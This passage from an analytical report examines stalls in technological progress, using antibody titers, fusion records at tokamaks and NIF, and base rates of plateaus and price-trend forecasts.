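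Purification better explains why so many processes stop near 5 grams. After removing the cells, operators pass the liquid through a column of beads coated with protein A, a bacterial protein that binds the stem shared by most antibodies. Acid then releases the antibodies and inactivates viruses. Further columns remove clumped antibody, DNA and leftover cell proteins, and a fine filter removes remaining viruses. The work of growing cells depends mainly on the volume of culture, but purification work depends on the mass of antibody, so doubling the titer doubles both the output of each tank and the load on the columns.

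Purification improved far less than cell culture did. According to the survey in BioProcess International, about 70% of the protein survived purification, at best twice the share in the early years, while titers had risen tenfold. Many plants could not handle more than 3 grams per litre, and very concentrated protein tends to clump. Kelley thought simple adjustments would let many existing plants purify up to 5 grams per litre. In 2017, Shukla and colleagues still considered purification the bottleneck. This is a limit of existing plants, and it will last only until a company decides that the extra protein is worth the investment in larger columns.

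Regulation slows change in products already on the market. A company that alters an approved process has to file for approval again and show that the drug is unchanged. Tian and colleagues raised titers by 10% to 19% just by increasing the dose of a selection chemical while multiplying the cells. To show that the change was safe to adopt, they compared the antibody's purity, electric charge, size and attached sugars, examined the cells' genes and repeated the process in tanks of up to 1,000 litres. Companies save up such improvements and file for several at once, often when they move to a new plant. This helps explain why the average titer of marketed products lags behind the best, but not why the best titers stopped rising, since a new drug has no approved process to change.

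### A stall or satisfied demand?

Kelley argued in 2009 that titers of 2 to 5 grams per litre were good enough for nearly all antibodies. He estimated costs for a plant with six 15,000-litre tanks running at full capacity. Raising the titer from 0.5 to 2 grams per litre cut the cost of making a gram of antibody from $124 to $33, and raising it to 5 grams per litre cut the cost to $16. The median wholesale price was about $8,000 a gram. On the same assumptions, doubling the titer to 10 grams per litre would save about $6 a gram, less than 0.1% of the price, and only if the plant could purify and sell twice as much.

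There was little need for the extra protein either. Kelley estimated world demand for antibodies and closely related drugs at about 7 tons in 2009. The tanks installed by 2007 could have made 70 tons a year at only 2 grams per litre, and his model plant alone could have made 10 tons at 5 grams per litre. He predicted that companies would put less effort into raising titers and more into quality and consistency. Kunert and Reinhart describe that shift as under way in 2016.

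The gap between the best processes and ordinary ones also suggests that demand had been met. Many processes still yielded about 5 grams in 2020, more than a decade after some companies had reported at least twice that. If a biological limit had been holding everyone back, ordinary factories should have caught up with the leaders. The 2015 survey suggested that some of the largest plants might be using only 10% to 20% of their capacity. Spare capacity remained a decade later, when BioPlan Associates (2025), the consultancy behind the survey, reported that capacity use had slipped slightly as new production lines opened faster than companies could fill them.

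Satisfied demand is a less convincing explanation for the small gains in output per cell. Yao and colleagues call the need for more productive cells urgent, and the number of engineering papers in the review rose from 7–12 a year in 2011–2013 to 17 or 18 in 2023 and 2024. Researchers kept trying, but their improvements did not get larger. Newer drugs such as bispecific antibodies, which bind two targets at once, are often harder for cells to make, so low titers can still make them expensive to produce. The stall in ordinary antibody titers therefore looks mostly like a choice, while the slow progress in output per cell looks more like a technical problem.

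### Proteins made without cells

Chemists can also build proteins directly, adding one amino acid at a time much as DNA makers add bases. Progress is measured by chain length, and failures compound as they do in DNA synthesis. If each addition succeeds 99.5% of the time, 78% of chains of 50 amino acids are complete, but only about 10% of chains of 450, roughly the length of an antibody's longer chains. Since the 1990s, chemists have worked around this limit by making short pieces and joining them, which has let them build proteins several hundred amino acids long. Chain length therefore increases more through occasional new methods than through steady improvement of one process, and a few record lengths are not enough to tell whether progress has stalled. Chemists have limited incentive to build longer chains, because cells already make full-length antibodies for tens of dollars a gram.

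## Fusion power: fast gains until the 1990s, then a long gap

Nuclear fusion, the merging of light atomic nuclei, powers the Sun, and physicists have been trying since the 1950s to use it to generate electricity. There is no commercial product yet, so they track progress by how close their experiments come to the conditions a power plant would need. In the main type of machine, the best-known measure rose about 40,000-fold between 1969 and 1995 but has not reached a new high since. On a second measure, a different type of machine passed the old record in 2021 and has since raised it sixfold.

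### What a fusion plasma must achieve

The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other and merge only if they collide very fast, which takes temperatures above 100 million degrees. At that heat the fuel is a plasma, a gas of free nuclei and electrons. Physicists measure its temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 11.6 million °C. Each reaction produces a helium nucleus with a fifth of the energy and a neutron with the rest. The neutron escapes, but the helium nucleus is charged, so magnetic fields can hold it in the plasma, where it heats the remaining fuel.

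The leading machine is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields keep the plasma off the walls. Heat leaks out all the same. The energy confinement time is the plasma's heat content divided by the rate at which heat leaks away, so a longer time means better insulation. Multiplying it by density and temperature gives the triple product:

$$n \times T \times \tau_E$$

Here $n$ is the number of nuclei per cubic metre, $T$ the temperature in keV and $\tau_E$ the energy confinement time in seconds.

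Scientific gain, or $Q$, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the plasma, or to the target in a laser experiment. At $Q = 1$, called scientific breakeven, fusion releases as much energy as the heating supplies. At ignition the plasma heats itself, so the operators can switch off the external heating, and $Q$ becomes infinite.

Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, derive the link between the two measures by balancing the heat that enters a steady plasma against the heat that leaves it:

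$$n\tau_E = \frac{3T}{(f_c + 1/Q)\,\langle\sigma v\rangle\,\varepsilon_F/4 - C_B\sqrt{T}}$$

The numerator comes from the plasma's heat content. In the denominator, $\langle\sigma v\rangle$ is the rate at which nuclei react at a given temperature, $\varepsilon_F$ is the energy of one reaction, $f_c$ is the fraction of that energy that stays in the plasma (one fifth), and $C_B\sqrt{T}$ is the loss through X-rays. This $Q$ counts only the heating that the fuel absorbs, which in a tokamak is about 90% of the total.

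$Q$ depends on density and confinement time only through their product, so a plasma that is twice as dense and leaks heat twice as fast has the same $Q$. Temperature enters in several places, so a change in it can't be offset in this simple way. Below 4.3 keV the plasma radiates more energy than the helium nuclei return to it, so it cannot ignite at any density. Above that, the reaction rate climbs steeply and then levels off, while the heat needed to keep the plasma hot keeps rising. The required triple product is lowest at about 14 keV, where an idealised uniform plasma needs $4.6 \times 10^{20}$ keV s/m³ for $Q = 1$ and $2.9 \times 10^{21}$ for ignition. *Measuring Progress in Fusion Energy* (Wurzel 2019) puts the requirement for a power plant at about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

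The triple product needed for breakeven depends on temperature. The American machine TFTR reached $7.9 \times 10^{20}$, the highest of any tokamak, which would be more than enough at a more favourable temperature. But its plasma was at 43 keV, where the formula requires about $1.3 \times 10^{21}$ for $Q = 1$, and the shot's actual $Q$ was 0.16. JET, a European tokamak in England, reached a $Q$ of 0.63 at 28 keV with a triple product about 40% lower. Temperature explains only part of this difference, because real plasmas are not uniform and the two machines heated theirs differently. A plasma can also be too cold. MagLIF, an American experiment that crushes a magnetised cylinder of fuel, reached $1.1 \times 10^{21}$ in 2018, but at only 2.6 keV, far too cold for breakeven at that triple product.

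### Did fusion outpace Moore's law?

*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) lists published results for dozens of machines. These are the best results from each decade for plasmas held by magnetic fields.

| Decade | Machine and year | Triple product (keV s/m³) | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | ZETA, 1957 | $9.0 \times 10^{14}$ | – |
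| 1960s | T-3, 1969 | $2.0 \times 10^{16}$ | 2.7 years |
| 1970s | Alcator A, 1978 | $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ | 0.9 years |
| 1980s | Alcator C, 1984 | $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ | 2.6 years |
| 1990s | TFTR, 1995 | $7.9 \times 10^{20}$ | 4.0 years |
| 2000s | LHD, 2008 | $5.2 \times 10^{19}$ | no record |
| 2010s | Alcator C-Mod, 2016 | $7.4 \times 10^{19}$ | no record |
| 2020s | JET, 2021 | $2.2 \times 10^{20}$ | no record |

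Fusion researchers often claim that their field once progressed faster than Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The claim is true for 1969 to 1995, when the triple product doubled about every 20 months and increased 40,000-fold. Doubling every two years would have produced an 8,000-fold increase. But the claim is false for the version of Moore's law with an 18-month doubling time, and it depends heavily on the starting year. Counting from ZETA, a British machine that predates the tokamak, the triple product doubled every 23 months, about the same rate as transistor counts under the two-year version.

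Nearly all of the triple product's lead over transistor counts comes from the 1970s. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported that T-3, an early tokamak, had heated a plasma's electrons to 1 keV, more than ten times hotter than anyone had achieved before. A British team flew to Moscow with a laser thermometer and confirmed the temperature, and laboratories around the world started building tokamaks. Over the next nine years the record triple product rose 1,200-fold. In every other period in the table, it grew more slowly than transistor counts.

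Growth in the record had thus already slowed sharply before it stopped. From 1978 to 1995 the record doubled every 3.4 years, about a quarter of the 1969–1978 pace on a logarithmic scale. If the turning point is instead 1976, when the American tokamak PLT held the record, the later pace is still only 40% of the earlier one. A single straight line from T-3 to TFTR hides this slowdown.

### Three decades without a tokamak record

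Wurzel and Hsu's table dates TFTR's record shot to 17 February 1995, although their text gives the year as 1996. ITER's *60 years of progress*, a history by the international organisation building the largest tokamak yet, credits Japan's JT-60 with the record. The two sources probably disagree because laboratories calculated confinement time in different ways. Wurzel and Hsu convert the figures to one method, by which the upgraded JT-60 peaked at $5.6 \times 10^{20}$ in 1998. By either account, the record dates from the 1990s.

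The highest $Q$ in a tokamak dates from 31 October 1997, when JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power. Wurzel and Hsu put that $Q$ at 0.63. The figure in ITER's history is 0.67, based on slightly less heating power.

JET ran on deuterium and tritium again in 2021 and 2023. Two shots released 59 and 69 megajoules, more fusion energy than any earlier experiment, at a $Q$ of 0.33 and 0.37. Both $Q$ values were below the 1997 figure, but the JET team wanted long pulses and rehearsals of the conditions planned for ITER rather than a higher $Q$. The record-$Q$ shot of 1997 had released only 14 megajoules, so energy per pulse rose about fivefold while $Q$ fell.

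Thirty-one years is far too long to be an ordinary gap between records. Between T-3 and TFTR, the longest gap in the table's record series was seven years, from Alcator C in 1984 to JET in 1991, and the earlier gap between ZETA and T-3 was only twelve. The triple product of tokamaks therefore reached a plateau. It is harder to tell whether the stall was abrupt. JET had reached $6.1 \times 10^{20}$ in November 1991, so the record rose by only 30% in the next three years and then stopped rising. The slowdown took perhaps four years, but with so few records it could have been quicker.

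A forecaster in 1995 could have expected much faster progress than followed. Extending the 1969–1995 trend puts the triple product at the level of a power plant by about 2000, and extending the slower trend since 1978 puts it there by 2004.

### Bigger machines

Heat has farther to travel to escape a large plasma, so larger tokamaks have longer confinement times, but they also cost more. According to ITER's history, the first tokamak, the Soviet T1, held 0.4 cubic metres of plasma. ITER will hold 840 cubic metres, six times as much as the largest tokamak now running. In 2019, Wurzel put ITER's cost at more than $25 billion.

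Breaking the triple product into its factors shows why size became so important. The last two columns give projected peak values for ITER and for SPARC, a smaller tokamak that the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building.

| | T-3, 1969 | TFTR, 1995 | SPARC | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density ($10^{19}$ nuclei/m³) | 2.25 | 6.6 | 40 | 10 |
| Temperature (keV) | 0.3 | 43 | 20 | 20 |
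| Confinement time (s) | 0.003 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 3.7 |
| Triple product (keV s/m³) | $2.0 \times 10^{16}$ | $7.9 \times 10^{20}$ | $6.2 \times 10^{21}$ | $7.4 \times 10^{21}$ |

Between T-3 and TFTR, temperature rose 143-fold, confinement time 93-fold and density only threefold. On a logarithmic scale, temperature accounted for nearly half of the growth in the product of the three. By the mid-1990s, raising the temperature further no longer helped, because TFTR's plasma was already hotter than the best range for a power plant. Further progress had to come from density and confinement time, and ITER's designers chose to raise confinement time thirteenfold by building a very large machine.

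This explains much of why growth slowed, but it doesn't show that physics forced a halt. SPARC's designers get most of their improvement from density instead. Their magnets use a high-temperature superconducting tape that earlier tokamak builders did not have, and stronger magnets can hold a plasma at higher pressure. If SPARC works, it will show that the next step required either better magnets or a giant machine, and only the giant machine was available for most of the gap.

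### Money

Congress cut the US fusion budget by about a third for 1996, to roughly $244 million, and TFTR closed the following year. But the record had already almost stopped rising between 1991 and 1995, and JET and JT-60 stayed open afterwards without beating TFTR. Lower budgets therefore explain why the United States did not build a successor better than they explain the slowdown.

The world kept spending on fusion but concentrated the money on ITER. ITER's cost would have funded the entire 1996 US fusion programme for about a century, ignoring inflation.

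Private investment in fusion companies came late. Wurzel counted just over $1 billion of it in the decade to 2019. In July 2026 Commonwealth Fusion Systems raised another billion, for a total of $4 billion, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. The company says its total is about 30% of all the capital the industry has raised, which implies some $13 billion worldwide. This money has not yet produced a record triple product. The best published triple product from a privately built tokamak in Wurzel and Hsu's tables, achieved by the British company Tokamak Energy in 2022, is less than a hundredth of TFTR's. However, most of the money is recent, and a large tokamak takes years to build. Many of the companies have also chosen designs with a lower triple product because they expect them to make cheaper power plants.

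### Waiting for ITER

The Soviet Union proposed an international fusion reactor, later named ITER, to the United States in 1985. The partners did not sign the treaty to build it until 2006, more than a decade after TFTR's record, and the schedule has slipped repeatedly since.

| Schedule | First experiments | Full magnetic energy | Deuterium–tritium fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | mid-2010s | – | – |
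| 2016 | 2025 | 2033 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2036 | 2039 |

The original start date comes from Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026), which puts the total delay at about 18 years and the extra cost of the latest delay at about €5 billion. Much of the delay came from manufacturing faults. At the end of 2021, leak tests found cracks up to 2.2 millimetres deep in the cooling pipes of the thermal shield. Chlorine left over from silver-plating had corroded metal already under stress from bending and welding. ITER's managers decided to replace all 23 kilometres of pipe, and workers had to lift a module out of the pit to reach it. 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла* adds that repairs to the edges of the vacuum vessel's sectors, which must fit together precisely for welding, took another three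 years and ended in 2026.

These 18 years are a little under half of the 39 years between TFTR's record and ITER's planned start. Even on the original schedule, ITER would have started about two decades after TFTR's record, and its first experiments would not have used the tritium needed for high fusion power. The slow decision to build ITER therefore accounts for about as much of the gap as the problems since then.

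The wait also changed other tokamak programmes. From the 2000s, according to ITER's history, those in the partner countries turned partly or wholly to supporting ITER by studying wall materials, exhaust heat and steady operation. China's EAST and South Korea's KSTAR, which both opened in that decade, have peaked at about $10^{19}$ in Wurzel and Hsu's tables, around an eightieth of TFTR's record.

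The change of aims can't explain the stall on its own, though. Researchers changed their aims because their machines were too small to raise the triple product much further, and a machine that could was already planned. Further progress depended on that single project, which nobody could divide into smaller ones, and the record didn't improve while the project was delayed.

### Lasers pass breakeven

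Meanwhile, another approach overtook the tokamaks. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder that holds a capsule of deuterium and tritium. The beams heat the cylinder's walls, which give off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the capsule's outer layer, and the recoil crushes the fuel. Inertia holds the fuel together for about a tenth of a billionth of a second. If the centre gets hot and dense enough, fusion spreads outwards through the colder fuel around it.

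| NIF shot | Laser energy (MJ) | Fusion energy (MJ) | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 1.8 | 0.014 | 0.01 |
| August 2017 | 1.7 | 0.053 | 0.03 |
| February 2021 | 1.9 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| August 2021 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.69 |
| December 2022 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 4.13 |

$Q$ doubled about every 15 months on average, but very unevenly. It hardly moved between 2017 and 2019, then rose almost eightfold within six months in 2021. It jumped because once the centre of the fuel releases enough energy to set off its surroundings, a small improvement in the implosion leads to a large increase in energy.

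NIF also shows how the choice of measure can hide progress. Its triple product fell slightly, from $1.7 \times 10^{22}$ in August 2017 to $1.6 \times 10^{22}$ in August 2021, while its fusion energy grew about 25-fold. Wurzel and Hsu explain that a strong burn blows the fuel apart sooner, which shortens the confinement time and lowers the triple product. They stop using the measure for NIF once a shot has reached a strong burn.

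Whether fusion stalled depends on which machines are counted. NIF passed TFTR's triple product in 2014 at the latest, so the record across all types of fusion stood for under twenty years, though the comparison favors NIF at its temperature of 5 keV. JET's $Q$ remained the record for 24 years, from 1997 to 2021, which was a plateau on any reasonable reading. A machine with a different design ended it, and tokamaks had not resumed their earlier rapid gains.

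### From scientific gain to electricity

At a $Q$ of 4.13, NIF is still a very long way from supplying electricity, because the measure starts counting when the laser light reaches the target and ignores the electricity that made the light. Wurzel and Hsu define the engineering gain as the electricity a plant sends to the grid divided by the electricity it uses to run its own fusion machine:

$$Q_{\text{eng}} = \eta_{\text{elec}}\,\eta_E\,(Q + 1) - 1$$

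Here $\eta_{\text{elec}}$ is the share of the output that the plant turns into electricity, and $\eta_E$ is the share of its own electricity that reaches the target or plasma as heating. The plant has a surplus only if the result is above zero.

A plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would recover about 2% of the electricity used in a shot at $Q = 4.13$, if NIF's lasers turned 1% of their electricity into light on the target. That 1% is probably generous. With lasers ten times as efficient, the plant would break even at a $Q$ of 24. At $Q = 100$, it would send the grid about three times as much electricity as it consumed, an engineering gain of about three. Wurzel and Hsu think a practical laser plant would need a $Q$ of at least 100. They put the minimum for a magnetic plant at 20, because a tokamak's heating systems waste far less electricity. If half the electricity reached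 the plasma, a $Q$ of 20 would also give an engineering gain of about three.

A plant would also need to fire quickly and cheaply. NIF's record shot released 2.4 kilowatt-hours of heat, enough to run a household oven for about an hour. Each test costs about $1 million, according to an Italian researcher who led an experiment there, cited in MeteoWeb's *Raggi gamma ed elettroni da laser* (2026). NIF took almost three years to achieve its first ten ignitions. A plant would need 5 to 20 pulses a second, according to OKDiario's *California fires the world’s largest energy laser at a target*, and even at the lowest rate it would use more than 400,000 targets a day.

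NIF, though, belongs to the programme that maintains American nuclear weapons without test explosions, and its operators are not trying to build a power plant. For one shot in the summer of 2025, physicists cut windows into the metal cylinder to let X-rays out, because they want to test how materials behave under intense radiation (Qubit, *A Földön valaha látott legfényesebb röntgensugarakat sikerült előállítani egy amerikai fúziós kísérletben*, 2026). The shot released 2.4 megajoules, well below the record, but it did what the physicists intended.

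### NIF, SPARC and ITER in late 2026

NIF's record of April 2025 still stood in November 2026. That month, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026) reported on a new capsule whose shell contains tungsten in a gradually changing concentration instead of a layer with sharp edges. Simulations had suggested that the sharp edges help shell material mix into the fuel and cool it. Two shots with the new capsule produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the closest comparable shot with the old one. One of them released 8.6 megajoules at a gain of 4.1, which matches the record, so it was probably the record shot itself. NIF achieved this without a more powerful laser, so it may be able to improve further. A year and a half without a record does not indicate a stall, since the wait between 2017 and 2021 was longer.

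No tokamak has reached breakeven yet. In January 2026 Commonwealth Fusion Systems' marketing chief said that SPARC was about 70% complete and would start up in 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The ‘Power Move’* (2026). By the end of July the company's head put it at about 80% and had no update on the completion date. If these percentages are reliable and the pace holds, assembly will finish in autumn 2027, leaving little time for testing and start-up that year. In *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post on the company's own site, Shankland (2026) expects SPARC to be the second machine, after NIF, to pass $Q = 1$. News reports often describe this as producing more energy than the machine consumes, but $Q$ counts only the heating power, not the power for magnets, cooling and other systems.

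ITER's assembly is going better than it was. The last sector of the vacuum vessel arrived on 2 October 2026, according to OKDiario's *Europa tardó 16 años en fabricar su parte de la cámara* (2026). Workers had lowered the sixth of nine modules into the pit in July, almost half a year ahead of schedule, and expect to install the last module in mid-2027. ITER should eventually produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a $Q$ of 10, but it will not generate electricity.

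### Past forecasts of fusion power

Fusion has a long history of missed forecasts. At a United Nations conference in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Early experiments seemed to support his optimism, but the neutrons that ZETA's team at first took as evidence of a hot plasma came from instabilities. ZETA's true triple product was more than five million times too low for a power plant. In 1980 a US law set the goal of running a demonstration plant by the turn of the century.

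These forecasts were about power plants, which can't be predicted from a trend in plasma performance alone. Wurzel and Hsu list cost and social acceptance as equally important, and the triple product doesn't measure how long the reactor walls will last or how often the machine will break down.

Many forecasts were also conditional. A 1976 US government plan set out five levels of funding and projected a demonstration reactor around 1990 at the highest level and none at the lowest. American spending later fell below the lowest level. Supporters of fusion often cite the plan to argue that too little funding, rather than the science, held fusion back. The plan makes the failed forecasts look more reasonable, but it can't prove that the faster schedules would have worked. The planners did not know about many of the problems that later machines ran into, and ITER is far behind schedule despite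 ample funding.

ITER's dates allow a cleaner test, because the partners kept paying for a design they had already chosen. In 2016 the first experiments were scheduled to begin in nine years, and in 2024 they were scheduled to begin in ten. Over the same eight years, the planned date for using deuterium–tritium fuel slipped by only four years, so that goal got closer at half the promised speed. At that rate, ITER would start using tritium in the 2050s instead of 2039, although recent progress on assembly gives some reason to expect less slippage.

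Private companies now make the boldest forecasts. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' marketing chief often answers the old joke that fusion is always thirty years away by saying it is two years away, referring to when SPARC will be switched on. The company's first power plant, ARC, is supposed to turn 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power into 400 megawatts for the grid in the early 2030s, according to Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026). That schedule leaves only a few years to learn from SPARC, finish the design and build the plant.

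SPARC will give the first direct evidence on whether the tokamak record stopped rising for lack of a suitable machine or because plasmas at higher triple products behave worse than physicists expect. If SPARC reaches its projected peak in 2027, the record will rise almost eightfold. Averaged over the 32 years since TFTR, that would still be one doubling every eleven years, compared with one every 20 months between 1969 and 1995.

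## How often technologies stop improving

Synthetic genes, antibody titers and tokamaks all stalled on at least one measure, but three well-known disappointments can't show how common stalls are. Estimating that requires a base rate, which is how often something happened in a comparable group of past cases. The available evidence is mixed. In one collection of long-running trends, progress stopped about once every 25 years, but in tests on dozens of product prices, forecasters who simply extended the trend did fairly well. These results differ partly because of how the researchers chose their cases.

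### Eighteen plateaus in eleven trends

In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts collected eleven data series in which progress had stopped or slowed. He identified changes in each chart by eye, without statistical analysis. He counted 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 21 years on average.

| Series | Data | Start of each plateau (length in years) |
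|---|---|---|
| Fuel efficiency of farm tractors, average | 1920–1970 | 1940 (30+) |
| Pulling force of locomotives, average | 1904–1967 | 1955 (10) |
| Efficiency of steam power plants, average | 1920–1970 | 1933 (5), 1943 (5), 1960 (10+) |
| Altitude reached by people, record | 1920–2023 | 1935 (16), 1970 (53+) |
| Land speed, record | 1898–1997 | 1909 (12), 1939 (24), 1970 (27+) |
| Structure height, record | 1950–2020 | 1963 (46) |
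| Superconducting temperature, record | 1910–2020 | 1988 (27) |
| Particle accelerator energy, record | 1930–2010 | 1935 (5), 1960 (20) |
| Light intensity, record | 1936–2010 | 1943 (17), 1976 (19) |
| Capacity times distance of optical fibre, record | 1975–2000 | 1985 (5) |
| Bridge span, record | 1900–2020 | 1937 (45) |

A plus sign marks a plateau that was still going when the data ended. The two accelerator entries are slowdowns rather than plateaus, because the record never completely stopped rising.

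Bridge spans are the simplest case. The record span grew from 1900, when the data become more complete, until 1937. It stayed roughly the same for the next 45 years, then grew again until the series ended in 2020.

The land speed record stopped rising three times, and the length of the middle plateau depends on how much progress is needed to end it. Drivers set no new record between 1939 and 1947, but Heninger ends the plateau in 1963 because he judged the progress before then too small to count. Counting only the years without a new record would shorten the plateau from 24 years to eight. After 1963, the record rose very quickly for a few years, then stopped again in 1970.

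Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. The first one discovered, mercury, had to be colder than 4.2 kelvin, or 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. The record temperature rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year, and physicists took the accepted theory to rule out anything much above 30. In 1986 a new kind of ceramic reached about 30 kelvin. A related material passed 90 the next year, and by 1988 the record was around 125. It then plateaued for 27 years, so a forecast that extended the burst of 1986–1988 would have been much too optimistic. But extending the older trend would have predicted only about 42 kelvin by 2015, far below the actual record.

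### A yearly risk of about 4%

Multiplying 23 periods by 20 years gives 460 years of progress, during which progress stopped 18 times. The yearly risk of a stop is therefore

$$\lambda = \frac{18}{460} \approx 0.039$$

or about 4%. If the risk is the same every year, the probability of a stop within $t$ years is

$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

This comes to a little under 15% within four years and about 32% within ten.

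This estimate rests on only eighteen stops. If they were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the risk of stopping would run from about 2.3% to 6.2% a year, or from 21% to 46% within ten years. They probably weren't independent, because five of them began between 1937 and 1943, around the Second World War. Without those five, the estimated risk falls to 2.8% a year, or 25% within ten years.

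The dates in the table give 25 periods of progress, totaling 468 years. Heninger counts 23 periods, with almost the same total.

### Does the 4% hold up?

Heninger was collecting examples of progress stopping, so he left out series without a plateau or slowdown. He took his series from Devendra Sahal's 1981 book *Patterns of Technological Innovation* and from AI Impacts' own study of sudden jumps, and neither is a random sample of technologies. One way to correct for selecting series that had plateaus is to ignore the first plateau in each. After their first plateaus, the eleven series had seven more stops in 208 years of progress, or 3.4% a year. Requiring at least one plateau therefore didn't inflate the estimated rate much for these eleven technologies.

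The eleven technologies may still be unusually prone to stopping. The nearest thing to a wider check is AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, for which Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for pauses followed by rapid catch-up. These were rare, but he mentions that many of the series contain pauses followed by similar or slower growth. He doesn't say how many, so the post suggests that the eleven are not unusual in having stalled but doesn't provide a better base rate.

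Eight of the series track records, which can go unbroken through bad luck alone, so they can overstate the risk of stopping. The three series of averages don't have this problem, and they stopped slightly more often, five times in 103 years, compared with 13 times in 365 years for the records. The difference could be chance, but it provides no evidence that bad luck in the records inflates the total.

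Seven series were still improving when their data ended. The calculation treats these unfinished periods correctly, because the 460 years of progress include the years observed and the 18 stops exclude any that may have come later. Four plateaus had not ended either, so the simple average of 21 years understates how long plateaus last. The table contains 376 years of plateau and 14 recoveries, which gives an average of about 27 years if the chance of recovery is the same every year.

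The choice of starting date also affects which plateaus a series includes. Heninger starts structure height in 1950, where he sees a clear trend begin, and this leaves out a much longer plateau. Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that nobody built anything taller than the tallest Egyptian pyramid for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311.

The assumption of constant risk looks weaker. In the first ten years of a period of progress there were five stops in 221 years, or 2.3% a year. In the second ten years there were ten stops in 113 years, or 8.8% a year. After that there were three in 134 years, or 2.2% a year. The first-decade figure is low partly because progress has to last several years before anyone would recognise it as a trend. But if the second-decade figure were right, a field that had progressed for ten years would have a less than even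 chance of going another ten without a plateau. Ten stops are too few to establish that, but they are a reason not to treat 32% as an upper limit.

The figure also includes only stops that are visible on a chart. A slowdown big enough to count as a stall can be hard to see there, and Heninger would probably not have identified the one in DRAM prices. The risk of a stall in these technologies must therefore be at least as high as the risk of a plateau, and is probably higher.

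Finally, a calendar year may be the wrong unit for measuring the chance that progress stops in a field that gains several orders of magnitude in a decade, as AI does on some measures. Lasers raised the record for light intensity by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years before it stopped rising in 1976. The record temperature for superconductivity took 77 years to rise only about thirtyfold, from mercury to its plateau. If progress stops because a technology reaches a physical limit, one that improves faster will reach its limit in fewer years, and a 4% chance per year is too low for it. If progress stops because of wars or budget cuts, the rate of improvement hardly matters, and a chance per calendar year is about right.

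### Price trends that mostly continued

Farmer and Lafond tested their method with 6,391 forecasts, at up to 20 years' range. They started from every possible year in each of the 53 cost histories and estimated the trend from the five most recent yearly changes. If their model of a steady trend plus random shocks is right, the errors should grow according to the formula

$$\Xi(\tau) = \frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

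Here $\tau$ is the number of years ahead and $m$ the number of past yearly changes used. $\Xi$ is the average squared error in the logarithm of the cost, divided by the square of the technology's yearly volatility (the typical size of its random shocks). The term $\tau$ comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The term $\tau^2/m$ comes from error in estimating the trend, which grows with every year the trend is extended. The fraction in front accounts for estimating the volatility from a few years of data.

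When a ten-year forecast is based on five yearly changes, $\Xi$ is 60, so the typical error is almost eight times the yearly volatility. With 16 yearly changes, the typical error is a little over four times the volatility. The real errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but they were larger. Farmer and Lafond accounted for most of the difference by allowing for streaks of good and bad years.

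Their forecasts became more accurate when based on more past data, up to at least 16 years. If rates of improvement often changed permanently, older data would have made the forecasts worse. This is probably the best evidence that price trends persist. But forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly too optimistic, as one would expect if some trends had slowed. Few of the series were long enough to test forecasts that far ahead.

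Farmer and Lafond showed that forecasters can estimate how wrong they are likely to be, but this doesn't show that stalls are rare, because the method's error margins are wide enough to include them. The logarithm of the price of solar panels, for example, has fallen by about 0.10 a year. With streaks included, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a typical ten-year error of about 0.73, or a factor of two in either direction. If the rate of decline halved immediately and permanently, the price after ten years would be about 1.65 times the forecast, which is within the typical error. Even a complete plateau would put the price at only 2.7 times the forecast, about 1.4 standard deviations above it.

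Farmer and Lafond's data provide weak evidence about whether to count in calendar years. Technologies that improve faster have larger random shocks. If a technology that improves ten times as fast as an ordinary one simply went through the same history in a tenth of the time, its yearly volatility would be only about 3.2 times as large, because shocks within a year partly cancel. If it instead had the same number of shocks a year, each ten times as large, its volatility would be ten times as large. One of their fits puts it at about five times, which is between the two and so doesn't settle the question. Yearly noise may also be a poor guide to stops.

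### Time or production?

Some forecasters extend a trend in production instead of a trend in time. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, relates the cost $C$ to the total number of units ever made, $x$:

$$C = B x^{-w}$$

$B$ and $w$ are constants for each technology, so every doubling of total production cuts the cost by the same percentage. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested this rule, known as Wright's law, and five others on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but an exponential trend in time was nearly as good. Errors grew at similar rates under all the rules they compared, with the square root of the logarithmic error rising by about 0.025 a year.

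The two rules did about equally well because production usually grew exponentially. If total production grows at a rate $g$, the cost under Wright's law falls at a rate $wg$, which is also an exponential trend. Lafond and colleagues later confirmed the similarity in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). When one rule made a large error, the other usually made a similar error in the same direction.

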